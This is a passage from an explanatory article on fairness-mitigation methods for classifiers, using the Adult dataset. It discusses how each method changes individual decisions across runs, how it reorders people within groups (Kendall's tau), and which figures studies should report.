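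| Method on Adult | Decisions changed in an average run | Decisions changed in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Group-specific thresholding | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| Reject-option classification | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial training | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Learned fair representations | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 18.9% | 0.1% |

The two post-processing methods affected nearly the same people each time, partly because they start from a finished model. Retraining that model could change who is affected. The result in the last row is partly due to the design of the exponentiated gradient reduction, which picks one of its classifiers at random for each prediction.

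Krco and colleagues also compared which people the five methods affected. On every dataset, fewer than 9% of the people affected by at least one method were affected by all five. This is a strict measure, because a single unstable method can bring the overlap close to zero. The methods also differed in accuracy, from 77.0% to 83.2% on Adult. Still, a bank that chose among the more accurate methods by their position on the plot would also be unknowingly choosing which applicants to affect.

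### Changing the order within a group

Mitigation can change how a model's scores rank applicants within the same group. A woman who ranked ahead of another woman may end up behind her, even though the purpose was to correct a difference between women and men.

Goethals and colleagues compared rankings of people before and after mitigation using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when half of the pairs are reversed. Across everyone in the Adult dataset, tau ranged from 0.32 to 0.77 for the pre-processing and in-processing methods, so about 34% of pairs were reversed at the lowest value and 12% at the highest.

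Some of those swaps are between men and women, which a fairness method is meant to produce. But the methods also reordered people within each group. Adversarial training had a tau of only 0.78 among women and 0.81 among men. For learned fair representations, tau was close to zero in both groups, so the new order was almost unrelated to the old one. Retraining an ordinary neural network would also reorder some people, and the study gives no figure for this, so mitigation may not have caused all of the moderate changes.

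Reordering can be right if the original ranking was biased within the group. Suppose past managers marked down mothers but not other women. Correcting the mothers' records would move some of them ahead of women without children, which lowering the cut-off for all women would not do. If managers had marked down all women by the same proportion, the order among women would already be correct and a lower cut-off would be enough. Goethals and colleagues prove that, in general, separate cut-offs for each group can produce every optimal fair decision if and only if the biased scores rank people within each group in the fair order.

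The simple forms of label bias and selection bias from the previous section preserve the order of people within each group, as long as label bias leaves most labels correct. Favier and Calders (2024), in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, prove that several standard fairness assumptions also imply that this order is preserved. They infer that if a fair model reorders people within a group, these assumptions must be false. But the assumptions may hold, and the method may have reordered people for no good reason.

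One check is whether the new ranking is more accurate in each group. On Adult, adversarial training raised the AUC from 0.811 to 0.834 for women and from 0.826 to 0.843 for men, so its reordering seems to have helped. Learned fair representations lowered both to about 0.50, no better than chance. This check relies on the recorded labels, so it can't show whether a ranking corrects bias in them.

Comparing rankings also avoids confusing a method's quality with the number of people it accepts. In the same tests on Adult, the share of people accepted ranged from 0.5% with learned fair representations to 39.3% with reject-option classification. Goethals and colleagues recommend comparing the scores first, then setting cut-offs to fit the number of places available and the chosen fairness metric.

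Comparing scores misses some reversals, however. Equalized odds post-processing changes some decisions at random without changing the scores, so tau stays at 1. A man with a high score can still be refused a loan while another man with a lower score gets one.

### Figures to report with the plot

A study can reveal levelling down by reporting every group's acceptance rate and true positive rate before and after mitigation, along with the overall acceptance rate. For the bank, these figures distinguish the expanding model from the restricting one.

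A group's acceptance rate can stay the same while different people are accepted, so a study also needs to count changed decisions by group and direction. If the bank rejected five men it had accepted and accepted five it had rejected, the men's rate would still be 25%, but ten men would have a different decision. On Adult, Krco and colleagues found that more than 37% of the changes made by the exponentiated gradient reduction worked against closing the gap, by rejecting women or accepting men. Some of these changes may have helped accuracy.

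They also recommend checking smaller groups. On the Adult dataset, most mitigation methods produced similar acceptance rates for men and women overall, but among people under about 26, one sex's rate was still less than half of the other's. Few people that young have high incomes, so a handful of decisions can change the ratio a lot. Reporting the counts behind it would help readers judge it.

To measure agreement across runs, researchers have to retrain the model several times. Ambiguity, the share of people on whom at least two of the models disagree, is easy to understand, but it never falls as models are added, so a figure from five runs isn't comparable with one from 50. It also treats an applicant accepted by one of ten models the same as one accepted by five. The share of model pairs that disagree distinguishes these applicants, at 20% for the first and 56% for the second.
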